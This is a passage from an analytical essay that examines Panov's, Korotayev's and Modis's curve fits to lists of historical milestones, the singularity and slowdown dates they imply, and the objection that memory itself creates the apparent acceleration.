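| 4 | Dinosaurs die out, mammals dominate | 66 million years ago | 43.5 million | Asteroid collision, mass extinction, 54.6 million |
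| 5 | Apes diversify | 22.5 million years ago | 18.1 million | First hominids, 28.5 million |
| 6 | Human line separates from the apes | 4.4 million years ago | 2.6 million | Chimpanzees and humans diverge, 5.1 million |
| 7 | First stone tools | 1.8 million years ago | 1.15 million | First stone tools, 2.2 million |
| 8 | Fire | 650,000 years ago | 250,000 | Domestication of fire, 325,000 |
| 9 | Standardised stone tools | 400,000 years ago | 275,000 | None |
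| 10 | Neanderthal culture, burials | 125,000 years ago | 85,000 | Earliest burials, 105,700 |
| 11 | Advanced hunting gear, art | 40,000 years ago | 29,500 | Rock art, 35,800 |
| 12 | Agriculture | 10,500 years ago | 5,000 | Agriculture, 11,000 |
| 13 | States, writing | 3500 BC | 2,850 | Wheel, writing, 4,907 |
| 14 | Empires, Socrates, Buddha | 650 BC | 1,165 | Greek democracy, Buddha, 2,437 |
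| 15 | Start of the Middle Ages | 515 | 985 | Fall of Rome, Muslim conquest, 1,440 |
| 16 | Manufacture, printed books | 1500 | 335 | Renaissance, printing press, 539 |
| 17 | Steam and electricity | 1835 | 115 | Industrial Revolution, 225 |
| 18 | Information revolution | 1950 | 41 | Transistor, structure of DNA, 50 |
| 19 | Collapse of the communist bloc, global information networks | 1991 | – | Internet, human genome, 5 |

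The gaps shrink at every step except one, between the arrival of fire and the standardised tools that followed.

### From gaps to rates

Panov plotted rates, one divided by each gap, so the 41-year gap after 1950 becomes 0.024 transitions a year. The main benefit is that the end date becomes visible, whereas on Kurzweil's chart the curve sinks towards zero and nothing marks an end. If the gaps shrink to zero at some date, the rate goes to infinity there, so the end date appears as a vertical line that the curve approaches but never crosses.

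Panov made his own estimate of the end date from the dates of the transitions. He assumed that they form a geometric progression, with the nth falling at t_n = t* − T/αⁿ. Here t* is the end date, T is the length of the whole period, and α is the factor by which each phase is shorter than the one before. Under this formula, log(t* − t_n) drops by log α at every transition, so plotting it against n = 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on gives a straight line. To find t*, one can make this plot for different end dates and choose the date that brings the points closest to a line.

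The result was α = 2.67 ± 0.15 and t* = 2004 ± 15 years. Each phase lasted a little over a third as long as the one before it, and the series converged at about the time Panov was writing. He concluded that humanity lives near the end of a four-billion-year cycle. He also noted that α was close to two earlier estimates, a value of 3 from the Australian economic historian Graeme Snooks and a range of 2.5 to 3 from Kapitza. Kapitza's estimate is weak support because Panov took part of his list from Kapitza's periods.

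The method is more sensitive to omitted events than the rate plot is. Each point's horizontal position is its serial number, so leaving out one event moves every later point one place to the left. On the rate plot, the same omission only merges two gaps into one.

Panov then continued the progression back in time. If the first phase of life lasted 2.5 billion years, the chemical phase before it should have lasted 2.67 times as long, or 6.7 billion years. Extending the fitted line directly gives 5.5 billion. But chemistry on the young Earth had less than 0.2 billion years to produce life, so the law is wrong by a factor of about thirty for the only gap outside his list that Panov tested.

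To keep the law, he proposed that the chemistry took place on older planets and that life, or its ingredients, drifted to Earth through space. If so, life across the Galaxy should share one chemical base and one chirality (the left- or right-handedness of its molecules), so the idea can be tested in principle. He called the proposal a hypothesis and wrote that his formula describes a pattern without explaining it and cannot support any serious prediction about the far future.

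### Korotayev's two fits

For each milestone, Korotayev took the rate y and the time x remaining until a trial date t*, and fitted y = C/x^β, where β sets the slope of the line on a log-log plot. He chose the t* that gave the smallest squared errors. For Modis's list the best fit was C = 2.054, β = 1.003 and t* = 2029. For Panov's it was C = 1.886, β = 1.01 and t* = 2027. He rounded both exponents to 1, which makes the formula a simple hyperbola, y = C/(t* − t).

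R², the share of the variation that a formula accounts for, was 0.9989 for Modis's list and 0.9991 for Panov's. Korotayev overstates what these values show when he takes them as a sign of extraordinary accuracy. The dates in the table reproduce his 0.9991 when the regression uses the logarithms of the rates. Those rates span a factor of sixty million, so an error of a third barely lowers R². For the transition 650,000 years ago, Korotayev's fitted equation gives a gap of about 394,000 years, while Panov's list has 250,000. Rounding the exponent to 1 is harmless for the list where it is 1.003, but for the list where it is 1.01, it shortens the expected gap after the origin of life by about a fifth.

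Panov's list rules out exponential growth as clearly as Modis's does. Its rate of milestones rose 2.6-fold over the 2.5 billion years after the origin of life and 2.8-fold over the 115 years after 1835, whereas exponential growth would have taken about the same time for both increases. When Korotayev plotted the best exponential curve for Modis's milestones next to the hyperbola, the exponential fit the points poorly and the hyperbola fit them closely.

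Under the rule behind the hyperbola, dy/dt = y²/C, the rate of milestones, y, increases at a speed proportional to its square. Its percentage growth is therefore proportional to its size, whereas an exponential quantity grows by the same percentage each year. In the fit that dates the singularity to 2029, the rate was growing by 0.5 per cent a year in 1829, 2 per cent in 1979 and 10 per cent in 2019.

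A later paper from big history, *A Potential Simple Analogous Heat Flow System*, reads the equation as complexity multiplied by a rate of learning that is itself proportional to complexity. This blurs a distinction Korotayev draws in an appendix between the level of complexity and the speed at which it grows. His y is the speed. The level, which he calls n, is the number of transitions so far, and it rises only logarithmically as the time left shrinks. The feedback works through this count, with each new transition multiplying the speed by roughly the same factor. His account also assumes that every transition, whether the Cambrian explosion or the collapse of the communist bloc, adds exactly one unit of complexity.

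### Two compilers and one equation

Korotayev did not believe the calculations at first. He had many complaints about how Modis and Panov described, selected and dated their milestones. He changed his mind when he fitted an equation to each of their lists, which they had compiled independently, and the two equations were almost the same.

Modis worked in Geneva and published in 2002, while Panov worked in Moscow and did not read Modis's article until Korotayev sent it to him in March 2018. Their reference lists do not overlap. Modis relied on Western scholarship in English. Of Panov's thirty references, eighteen were by Russian scientists, nine were Russian translations of Western works, and three were in English. Korotayev used the Russian version of Panov's list because the English one added articles from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, which Modis had also consulted. Neither Modis nor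 Panov had tried to fit a hyperbola of this kind. Korotayev found the two exponents, both so close to 1, even more striking than the two dates.

He also argues that the lists are very different. One has 27 entries and the other 20, and only the origin of life has the same name and date on both. He considers the match especially weak between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, where Modis has ten milestones and Panov seven.

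The last column of the table suggests much more overlap than that. Nineteen of Panov's twenty transitions have a counterpart on Modis's list, usually with a date within a third of Panov's. Modis's eight extra entries, including flowering plants and techniques for starting fire, mostly fall between the shared ones. The two sets of events are not independent even though their bibliographies are separate, because Panov starts five of his phases at the boundaries of standard geological eras and periods, which palaeontologists use in every language.

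The agreement on the date depends on very few points. Moving t* by 25 years changes the time left until t* by about 0.2 per cent for agriculture, 5 per cent for 1500, 13 per cent for 1835 and 32 per cent for 1950. The last few gaps therefore determine the date almost entirely, and both lists have a milestone in 1950 and the next in the 1990s, 41 years later on Panov's list and 45 on Modis's. Any list of milestones spread evenly in logarithmic time gives an exponent of about 1, whether the spread comes from history or from the compiler's memory.

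Korotayev's comparison makes it unlikely that one compiler's odd choices, or a deliberate search for a hyperbola, created the curve. But it cannot show whether the pattern lies in the events or in how educated people of the late twentieth century divided up the past.

### A hyperbola from new combinations

*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2025), by the Rome-based physicists Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, reaches the same equation from a different starting point, the "adjacent possible". This is the set of things that are one step away because their parts already exist. New things come from combining old ones, so the number of possible novelties grows much faster than the number of existing things.

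Suppose three elements exist, and a combination of k elements succeeds with probability 0.5ᵏ. The expected number of novelties is 3 × 0.5 from single elements, 3 × 0.25 from pairs and 0.125 from the triple, or 2.375 in total. With four elements the total is 4.06, and with five it is 6.59. The total for n elements is 1.5ⁿ − 1, so each extra element multiplies it by roughly 1.5. If M milestones have happened and a combination of k of them succeeds with probability αᵏ, new milestones appear at a rate proportional to (1 + α)ᴹ. Differentiating this with respect to time shows that the rate grows in proportion to its own square, as in Korotayev's equation.

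The derivation shows that feedback through combinations is enough to produce the hyperbola, but not that milestones really combine in this way. Bellina and colleagues know of no specific mechanism, so they assume that any recombination of milestones might matter. For some pairs, such as an asteroid impact and the fall of Rome, it is hard to say what the combination would produce.

Their refits also gave different end dates. Three analyses of the two lists now exist.

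| Analysis | End date from Modis's list | End date from Panov's list |
|---|---|---|
| Panov | – | 2004 ± 15 |
| Korotayev | 2029 | 2027 |
| Bellina and colleagues | 2058 ± 18 | 2016 ± 3 |

Part of the spread comes from an error by Bellina and colleagues, who count Modis's dates back from 2020, although he counted from 2000. Their 2058 should be about 2038. The three dates for Panov's list still differ by 23 years. Bellina and colleagues conclude that a reliable date is almost impossible to obtain, because it depends so heavily on where the data stop and how one fits them.

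They also argue that the hyperbola reaches infinity because it treats time as continuous, while real systems change in separate steps. A formula that moves forward in fixed steps, say one year at a time, gives a finite number at every date, however fast it grows. To illustrate this, they forecast the next two milestones for 2045 and 2065, the second after their own end date of 2058.

This example is less convincing than the general point, because each step in the forecast is as long as the current gap, so the steps shrink too. If the forecast continues in the same way, each gap is about a third shorter than the last, and the series still converges, at around 2103. If Modis's dates are counted correctly, the next two milestones would fall around 2025 and 2045, and the series would converge around 2083.

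### Slowdown or singularity

Korotayev interprets the date in the late 2020s as a sign of an inflection point, after which evolution on Earth will slow down for a long time. He does not expect the rate of milestones to shoot upwards then. His main reason is that world population followed a hyperbola with almost the same end date until the early 1970s, then departed from it. He thinks technology and the economy also began to slow a few decades before the date, and cites studies of scientific and economic growth. Panov later studied the slowing of technological and scientific growth. The American researcher David LePoire attributes the slowdown to more expensive energy, limited resources, fewer fundamental discoveries in physics and the cost of protecting the environment.

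Others in big history hold a similar view. According to *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity*, the hyperbolic trend points to a singularity within decades but will probably not continue, just as hyperbolic population growth did not.

None of this evidence comes from the milestones. The gap after 1950 on Panov's list is 41 years, as Korotayev's rounded formula predicts, so the list doesn't show a slowdown that began in the 1970s. Modis's last gap is seven years longer than the formula predicts, but many earlier gaps differ from it by a larger percentage.

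Bellina and colleagues object that a slowdown comes from outside limits, such as finite resources, which the equation leaves out, so its end date can't be used to predict when growth will slow. They also think Korotayev is wrong to treat the population curve and the milestone curve as products of one process, because the first describes a number of people and the second describes a rate. Korotayev makes the same distinction but argues that the two are linked because a larger population speeds up the next transition. If Bellina and colleagues are right, his precedent is much less relevant, and the case for a slowdown has to rest on direct evidence about technology and the economy.

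Nazaretyan took the opposite view from Korotayev, who quotes him at length. He argued that around the middle of the century the curve "turns into a vertical", with the speed of evolution tending to infinity and the intervals between transitions shrinking to zero. He expected a change more profound than the agricultural or the modern revolution. Taken literally, the formula for Panov's list gives transitions after 1991 in about 2010, 2019, 2023 and 2025, and then several a year.

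Nazaretyan presented the mid-century date as the nearly unanimous result of independent work by Snooks, Panov and Kurzweil. Korotayev replies that Snooks did not calculate a singularity, that Kurzweil never extended a hyperbola, and that Panov's date was 2004. Panov's list was also not independent of Nazaretyan, since he used Nazaretyan's criteria to choose his transitions. Nazaretyan could still have been right that something extraordinary lies ahead, but a hyperbola must stop fitting before its end date, so it gives no information about what that would be.

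### Cosmic slowdown and planetary acceleration

Panov's list begins with life on Earth. Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, applied the same method to the universe before that and found that development slowed down instead of speeding up. He listed its phases from the first instant after the Big Bang to about 9.2 billion years later, when the third generation of stars became dominant. In the first hundred-thousandth of a second, new phases came at a rate equivalent to trillions a year. By the end, the rate had fallen to about one in eight billion years. The curve that best fit these rates was y = 0.549/x, where x is the time since the Big Bang, with an R² of 0.999996. It looks like a mirror image of the curve for Earth.

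Korotayev gives the two curves different causes. The early universe became more complex because cooling allowed quarks to form protons and neutrons, which then formed nuclei and, later, atoms. The cooling was extremely fast at first and then slowed, and the growth of complexity slowed with it. He sees the cause on Earth as internal, because a more complex system needs less time to reach its next transition. He considers it an open question why such different mechanisms produce the same type of curve.

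Most of the likeness comes from arithmetic, as the paper concedes when it calls the correlation "too good". Nearly every early phase ends at least ten times later than it begins, so its length almost equals the time at which it ends. The quark epoch, for example, ran from a trillionth of a second to ten millionths of a second after the Big Bang, so its length is about ten millionths of a second and its midpoint about five millionths. Korotayev plots one divided by the length against the midpoint, and for any phase of this kind the two numbers multiply to about one half. His fitted constant of 0.549 is close to that, and other phases with dates as far apart would have given nearly the same result.

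The paper then applies a stricter test of whether ten cosmic events follow one another at a constant ratio. The fit is looser, with an R² of 0.97, and each event comes on average about forty million times later than the last. The slowdown is not in doubt, because cosmologists have dated the early phases independently of any theory of complexity, but its exact symmetry with life on Earth lacks support.

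The split also conflicts with Korotayev's earlier fit. The 2018 analysis uses the six billion years between the formation of the Milky Way and the origin of life as the first point on the accelerating curve, but the 2024 analysis places most of that period in the cosmic slowdown, which lasts until about 4.6 billion years ago. Panov also needs those six billion years, which his long chemical phase covers, to be part of the acceleration. Starting both lists with the origin of life would remove the conflict, but the hyperbola would then describe only events on Earth.

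## Modis's logistic reading of the same milestones

Korotayev expects a slowdown because of what has happened to population and technology, while Theodore Modis thinks the milestones themselves show one. Modis is a business forecaster who has fitted logistic curves to oil production, road deaths and the spread of AIDS. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he merged thirteen lists into 28 canonical milestones, one more than Kurzweil's chart has, because Modis's list starts with the Big Bang. He fitted an exponential and a logistic curve to them, preferred the logistic, and concluded that change had passed its fastest point around 1990.

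### Complexity as one divided by the gap

Modis set out to measure how complexity has grown since the Big Bang, although he admits that nobody has a satisfactory definition of complexity or a practical way to measure it. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who asked whether a cucumber is more complex than a Cadillac. He gets around this problem by comparing milestones only with one another.

Modis reasons that a milestone is more important if it adds more complexity to the world, and also if the world then stays unchanged for longer. He therefore defines a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one, or I = ΔC × ΔT. He then assumes that all the canonical milestones are equally important, so the complexity each one adds, ΔC = I/ΔT, depends only on the time until the next one.

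The values he gives correspond to I = 1 with time in years. The transistor, nuclear energy and the structure of DNA, which he groups at 1950, came 50 years after modern physics, so modern physics added 1/50, or 0.02. The Internet came 45 years later, so the 1950 group added 0.022. No milestone had followed the Internet by 2002, so the 28 milestones give 27 values.

Oddly, this measure implies that the 1950 group added some 42 million times as much complexity as life did, because about 1.9 billion years separate the origin of life from the first complex cells. The calculation uses only dates, and "complexity" is another name for the rate of milestones that Korotayev plots directly. David LePoire, who also expects a slowdown, concedes in *Tickling the Dragon’s Tail of Complexity* that complexity is not well defined or measured.

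Modis's argument depends mostly on the assumption that the milestones are equally important. He defends it by keeping only the top events, which he expects to have a high average importance with little spread around it. His definition gives no way to check this, because he has no separate measure of importance. If importance fell by about half from each milestone to the next, as the gaps between them do, the complexity added per milestone would not have grown.

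### Two curves and two forecasts

Modis plots the complexity of each milestone against its position in the list, not its date. Plotted against time, the curve would be flat for billions of years and then almost vertical, and he thought no exponential or logistic function could describe it.

His exponential fit is ln ΔC = 0.7554x − 23.749, where x is the milestone number. His logistic fit is the bell-shaped rate of a logistic curve:

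ΔC = Mα / [(1 + e^(−α(x − x₀))) (1 + e^(α(x − x₀)))]

M is the ceiling that total complexity approaches, α sets how steeply it rises, and x₀ is the milestone number at the peak of the bell curve. The best fit has M = 0.1375, α = 0.7735 and x₀ = 27.89. Milestone 27 falls in 1950 and milestone 28 in 1995, so 27.89 corresponds to about 1990.

Modis reports a confidence level of 70 per cent for the logistic and 30 per cent for the exponential. Each figure is the chance of a misfit at least as large as the one he found if the curve is true and his error estimates are correct, not the probability that the curve is right. By the usual standards, neither figure is low enough to reject its curve.

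The two curves lead to very different futures.

| Gap after milestone | Logistic fit | Exponential fit |
|---|---|---|
| 28 (Internet) | 38 years | 13.4 years |
| 29 | 45 years | 6.3 years |
| 30 | 69 years | 3.0 years |
| 31 | 124 years | 1.4 years |
| 32 | 245 years | 0.7 years |
| 37 | 10,800 years | about 5 days |

The logistic curve put the next milestone after the Internet (1995) in 2033, while the exponential curve put it in about 2008.

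On the exponential curve, all future milestones would arrive in less than 26 years, so people still alive in 2026 would have seen "all the change that can ever take place". Modis rejects this as contrary to common sense and takes the logistic forecast instead. His argument is a good reason not to extend the exponential to its end, but it does not favour the logistic in particular, because gaps that settled at a constant 40 years would also avoid the absurdity. The long decline in the table comes from the symmetry of the formula he chose.

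### The hyperbola inside the exponential

In Modis's exponential, x counts milestones, so the growth is exponential per milestone rather than per year. With a slope of 0.7554, each milestone adds e^0.7554, or 2.13, times as much complexity as the one before. Each gap is therefore 47 per cent of the previous one. The gaps after 1995 are 13.4, 6.3, 3.0, 1.4 years and so on. They add up to 13.4/(1 − 0.47), or about 25 years, so the series ends around 2020.

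Like Schmidhuber's halving series, this series amounts to a hyperbola in calendar time, 1.89/(t* − t), with t* at about 2020. Korotayev's hyperbola for the same list has 2.05 in place of 1.89 and t* at 2029. Modis noted in a footnote that the total is finite, but he kept the word "exponential".

Let C be the total complexity so far, and treat the milestone number as a smooth variable. On the exponential curve, each milestone adds an amount proportional to C, say αC. The gap between milestones is one divided by that amount, so milestones arrive at a rate of αC per year. Multiplying complexity per milestone by milestones per year shows that complexity grows by (αC)² per year. This is proportional to the square of C, so the growth is hyperbolic.

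On the logistic curve, a milestone adds αC(1 − C/M), and the same multiplication gives growth of [αC(1 − C/M)]² per year. While C is far below the ceiling M, it again follows a hyperbola. Growth is fastest when C reaches half of M, then slows in a mirror image of its rise. The logistic and hyperbolic readings therefore describe almost the same past and diverge only near the end of the list.

LePoire derived this equation differently in *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History*. He wanted a curve that starts like accelerating returns, which he writes as y′ = ky², and levels off like a logistic, y′ = ky(1 − y). He combined the two into y′ = k[y(1 − y)]², which is Modis's logistic in calendar time, with y standing for C/M. He also remarks that Modis's data could be either the first half of a logistic curve or a sequence that ends in a singularity.

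Modis concluded from this symmetry that if the universe has reached the midpoint of its complexity after 15 billion years, it should end in roughly another 15 billion. He saw no real conflict with the expected end of the solar system in some 5 billion years. But the answer depends on where the list starts. A list that began with the formation of the Earth would put the end about 4.5 billion years away, and one that began with the domestication of fire would put it less than a million years away. In each case the midpoint is close to the present, so the time remaining is about as long as the period the compiler chose to cover.

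### Curves within curves

Modis also saw smaller steps in his data, in which the gaps shrank quickly for a while and then held roughly steady. He drew seven S-curves through them. Unlike the large curve, which describes the total amount of complexity, these describe its speed. Their midpoints are:

- star formation, 10 billion years ago
- multicellular life, 1 billion years ago
- upright walking and stone tools, 4 million years ago
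- fire, 308,000 years ago
- rock art, 38,000 years ago
- writing and the wheel, about 6,000 years ago
- the steam engine, 225 years ago

In Modis's logistic reading, the Cambrian explosion was one of many events in a long steady period rather than a turning point, and complexity grew at a fairly constant rate during the twentieth century. That rate should fall next.

Modis calls the case for the seven curves less rigorous because each stretch has too few milestones and too much scatter for a proper fit. He drew the curves only to guide the eye. His canonical dates do not support the long steady period either, since the gaps between milestones shrink from 220 million years after the Cambrian explosion to 12 million years by the time of the first orangutans.

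LePoire's nested curves are more regular. He divides the history of life into three phases by how each stores information. Biological evolution, which uses DNA, began about 5 billion years ago. Human evolution, which relies on brains, began about 5 million years ago, and civilisation, which relies on writing, about 5,000 years ago. Each phase starts a thousand times closer to the present than the one before. He splits each phase into six steps, each about three times faster than the last, since six factors of √10 (about 3.16) multiply to 1,000. Civilisation's steps so far are cities, a commercial revolution 1,500 years ago, science and exploration 500 years ago, industry 150 years ago and information technology 50 years ago.

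Much of this regularity comes from rounding. Every date in LePoire's table is a 5 or a 15 followed by zeros, so any two neighbouring dates differ by a factor of 3 or 3.3. He offers the table as a possible way to organise events, which is fair, but it cannot be evidence that the events' actual dates differ by a constant factor.

He expects six or seven steps because of a pattern in the history of physics. He found that discoveries in each subfield followed an S-curve, and that the subfields together formed a larger S-curve with its midpoint in the 1920s, the decade of quantum mechanics. A complete curve would have about seven subfields. LePoire says the reason for this number is unknown, though he suggests that a first step of about a sixth of the problem is large enough to be useful and small enough to manage. The physics example has an advantage over the milestones because its supposed peak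 was a century ago, so anyone can compare the pace of discovery before and after it.

### The last gap decides

The logistic and exponential fits are hard to tell apart over most of the milestones. They differ most on the last gap, the 45 years between the 1950 group and the Internet. Modis's formulas give 42 years for this gap with the logistic curve and 29 with the exponential curve.

The logistic fits the milestones better than the exponential, but the size of its advantage depends partly on assumed errors. Modis measured each curve's misfit with χ², which adds up the squared distances between data and curve, each divided by the squared error of its point. The total is 28.3 for the exponential and 20.2 for the logistic, which has one more adjustable parameter. This would be strong evidence for the logistic if all the errors had been measured. But Modis could estimate an error from the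 spread between lists only when several lists included the event, and most of the thirteen lists neglect the twentieth century. For milestones with a single entry, including those of the last hundred years, Modis "arbitrarily" used the average error. A larger error on the last gap would shrink the difference between the curves.

Adding one milestone would also reverse the result, from a coming slowdown to an imminent singularity. Kurzweil's list includes the personal computer, fourteen years before the World Wide Web. If Modis had included it at that distance from the Internet, his 45-year gap would have split into gaps of 31 and 14 years, close to the 29 and 13 that the exponential curve predicts.

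The data also contain no part of the decline, because the logistic peaks at 27.89, after the last of the 27 values. The rising part alone gives little information about the ceiling, since logistic growth starts out like an exponential.

In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), his review of Kurzweil's book, Modis was much more cautious about the fits, writing that there were "too many uncertainties involved to take these fits seriously". He also tried a cruder method, based on how much growth usually remains once people notice an exponential trend, which put the peak at milestone 32, or about 2020. Milestones would then come every half a year, whereas the original fit never allows gaps shorter than 38 years. He described the two estimates as in good agreement given how crude the methods were. Both predict a peak, but the rates of change they give for it differ by a factor of about 75.

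### The dispute with Kurzweil

Modis reports that Kurzweil objected to inferring complexity from the gaps between milestones, because the gaps kept shrinking while complexity sometimes fell, for example in mass extinctions. Modis agreed that complexity may seem lower just after an extinction, but replied that the loss makes room for new species, so complexity is higher than before by the next milestone. This is biologically plausible, but Modis's measure cannot test it, because he defines a shorter gap as a larger addition to complexity.

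Modis and Kurzweil's larger disagreement is about whether exponential growth has limits. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) argues that no natural process grows exponentially forever, and that every exponential is the early part of an S-curve. According to Modis, Kurzweil answers that new paradigms will keep replacing old ones until after the Singularity.

Modis replies that a chain of S-curves, like a single one, has a ceiling. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves. In both cases, the waves formed one larger S-curve that levelled off. These examples show that a chain can end, but they don't help predict when the chain in computing will end, because computing has no equivalent to the supply of elements or useful railway routes that anyone can count in advance.

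To estimate the ceiling, Modis used Kurzweil's "knee", which he took to mean the point where an exponential trend begins to seriously affect society. In 2006 he judged from world population, American oil production and Moore's law that the knee comes at 3 to 28 per cent of the ceiling. In 2012 he narrowed the range to 7 to 13 per cent, which implies at most a fourteenfold increase after the knee.

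Computing has not followed this rule. By Kurzweil's figures, computing per dollar grew about 11,200-fold after 2005, when he placed the world near the knee. Either the knee came much later than Kurzweil thought, or three examples were too few to support a general rule. Both explanations weaken Modis's method, which requires forecasters to identify the knee at the time.

Kurzweil has also rejected forecasts of the kind that Modis makes from the exponential fit. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) answered an essay in which Kelly had cited Drum's extended countdown chart. He called the extension "utterly invalid" because, as he had told Drum, the time axis was not linear. Modis's axis of milestone numbers is not linear in time either. The exponential forecast of milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018 is therefore Modis's own, and Kurzweil never endorsed it.

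### Entropy and a cup of coffee

*Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis 2024, first published in a journal in 2022) gives a theoretical reason for the bell shape. Modis defines entropy as the amount of information needed to describe a system's exact state, and complexity as the system's capacity to take in information at a given time. Complexity is then the rate at which entropy grows, or C = dS/dt. If entropy follows an S-curve towards a maximum, complexity must rise and then fall.

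His main illustration is a cup of coffee with cream, which the physicist Sean Carroll and two colleagues simulated. At the start, the cream lies on top of the coffee. Entropy is low, and so is complexity, because the arrangement is simple to describe. Once the two have mixed completely, entropy is at its highest, but complexity is low again because the even mixture is also simple to describe. In between, complexity peaks because swirls and tendrils make the cup hard to describe.

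The new theory changes what the 2002 numbers mean. In 2002, each milestone's value was the complexity it added, and the total was the complexity of the universe, which would keep rising towards a ceiling, but more slowly. In the later article, the same values represent complexity itself, and their total represents something akin to entropy. The same bell curve now implies that complexity is about to fall. Modis presents this as his original conclusion, but it is a much stronger claim.

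The coffee cup is also a poor match for human history because it is a closed system, which nothing enters or leaves, while the Earth receives energy from the sun and loses heat to space. Modis accepts that the milestones describe an open system. His definition, C = dS/dt, does not fit his calculation either, because it is a rate per unit of calendar time and his values are amounts per milestone. Converting them to rates per year means multiplying them by the number of milestones per year, which squares them, as in LePoire's equation.

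Modis adds that the exponential fit predicted five milestones by 2021 and that he had seen none. He expected the next two in 2033 and 2078. The biochemist and Nobel laureate Paul Boyer had given him a list of past milestones that ended with two future ones: humans' devastation of species and the environment, and humans' disappearance. More optimistically, Modis suggested a cluster of advances in AI, robotics and biotechnology for 2033, and teleportation or the creation of life for 2078. The curve gives only dates, so any of these events would confirm it equally well.

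### Artificial intelligence as a milestone

Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, decided that the next milestone had already happened. He dates the emergence of AI to 2023, ten years before his forecast, and ranks it with the Internet and nuclear energy. He also rebuilt the list, which now has 14 milestones and covers only human history, from the domestication of fire 700,000 years ago to AI. Its main sources included Boyer's list, Sagan's calendar, and 25 milestones that ChatGPT generated and Modis checked and edited.

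Modis dropped the earlier milestones mainly because their complexity is too small to affect the fit. He also presents this as a sign that the result is robust, since the trend stays purely exponential until the Renaissance. But it means that the bell curve is based on about five gaps between milestones.

The early arrival of AI counts both for and against the 2002 model. AI came 28 years after the Internet, much closer to the logistic forecast of 38 years than to the exponential forecast of 13.4. But 38 years was the shortest gap the logistic curve allowed. Under that model, the rate of milestones should have peaked around 1990, yet by Modis's own dating it kept rising. On the new list, each gap is shorter than the last, from 433,000 years after fire to 55, 44 and 28 years at the end.

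The best evidence in the new list for a slowdown is that the gaps have been shrinking less quickly. Up to the 55-year gap, each was on average about 41 per cent as long as the one before. The next two were 80 and 64 per cent as long. If the shrinking kept slowing, the gaps would stop getting shorter and might eventually widen. But the drop from 80 to 64 per cent suggests a return towards acceleration.

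Modis refitted the logistic curve and again found a peak between the last two entries. He had got the same result in 2002, when he tested his method on thirteen transitions chosen by Richard Coren.

| List | Entries | Fitted peak | Date of peak | Last entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modis, 2002 | 28 | 27.89 | about 1990 | Internet, 1995 |
| Coren | 13 | 12.83 | about 1860 | Digital computing, 1945 |
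| Modis, 2025 | 14 | 13.75 | about 2016 | AI, 2023 |

Modis took the agreement between his list and Coren's as some corroboration, though he thought it was partly luck. The 130 years between the two dates matter less than where the peaks fall on the lists. In all three cases the peak comes just before the last entry. (The forecasts in the 2025 paper fit a peak at 13.25 better than the 13.75 he prints, but both fall between the last two entries.) A real peak in the pace of history should stay at the same date when the list gets longer, but when Modis added one more milestone, the peak moved from about 1990 to about 2016.

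Modis also compares the new curve with population. By his fit, world population growth peaked in 1997, about 25 years before complexity. He suggests that the lag is the time a newborn takes to become an adult who adds complexity to the world, but says this is not proof. Any two curves with one peak each will have some lag between them, and here the date of the complexity peak depends on the last milestone in the list. He notes that the baby boomers' lives span the peak of complexity, and he recommends flattening the curve by slowing down so that people can enjoy complexity for longer.

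The new fit puts the next milestone of comparable importance between 2050 and 2052, depending on whether Modis uses all 128 events he collected or only the 56 that his sources mention at least twice. With the full set, the milestones after that fall in 2092, 2163, 2310 and 2634. AI's contribution to complexity is still unknown because it depends on when the next milestone comes. If something as important as the Internet arrived in the 2030s, Modis's formula would give AI a higher value than any earlier milestone, and the peak would have to move again.

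## The objection that memory creates the acceleration

In both of Modis's fits, history peaks just before the last milestone on his list, although he made the lists more than two decades apart. The pattern may arise because people know the recent past in far more detail than the distant past, so a list from any century might show gaps between milestones that shrink towards the date it was made. If so, the countdown charts would look much the same whether or not history had sped up.

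### Schmidhuber's doubts about his own list

Schmidhuber himself raised the possibility that memory creates the acceleration in his list. The list counts back from 2040 in 80-year lifetimes and places the bow and arrow at 256 lifetimes before that date, writing at 64, Greek democracy at 32, and the second industrial revolution (electricity and combustion engines) at 2.

A list like this is easy to fill, because when events are grouped this loosely, something important will be close to almost any date. The entry for 8 lifetimes before 2040, or about 1400, includes the Mongol Empire, guns, voyages of exploration, the Renaissance, Western printing and the Reformation. The Mongol Empire reached its greatest extent around 1279 and the Reformation began in 1517, so the entry covers some 240 years, while his error margin of about 10 per cent allows a span of only about 130.

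Schmidhuber's survey of the history of AI, *2006* (2007), extended the list to 2020 and 2030. In both papers he tells readers to take the list with a grain of salt. He explains that he was born in 1963, would very much like to witness the Omega point, and should not expect to live long past 2040, so he might notice patterns that suit his wishes and ignore others. He adds that the historians whose lists Kurzweil collected might have a similar bias, since they are all contemporary.

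Schmidhuber then imagines a historian in 1525 who looks back on Western printing in about 1444, the European rediscovery of America 48 years later, and the Reformation 24 years after that. If each gap is half the one before, the next gaps are 12, 6 and 3 years, and the whole series lasts 96 years, so history converges in 1540. The dates need not be exact, since the same method gives about 1554 with 1450 for printing and 1517 for the Reformation. The example shows only how easily a historian could have made such a prediction, and Schmidhuber doesn't claim that any did.

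His explanation is that individuals and societies may give the same amount of memory to each stretch of the past, with each stretch twice as long as the more recent one next to it. For example, history books would give about as much space to the period between two and four lifetimes ago as to the period between four and eight. The few remembered events would then always seem to speed up towards the present, which might be why there have always been prophets saying the end is near. He offers this as a hypothesis and does not measure how much space history books give to each period.

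### Kelly's argument that the end is always now

Kevin Kelly made a related objection in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, which he posted on The Technium in 2006 and reposted twenty years later. He argues that every chart of this kind seems to end at the moment when somebody draws it. He starts with Drum's extended chart in the Washington Monthly and asks what people would have seen at other dates. If Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, he would have concluded that the singularity was happening then. (Franklin died in 1790, but the argument applies to anyone alive in 1800.) The same would have been true when radio was invented or when cities appeared, and Kelly expects it to be true in the year 3006. He calls the singularity "a traveling mirage that moves along with us".

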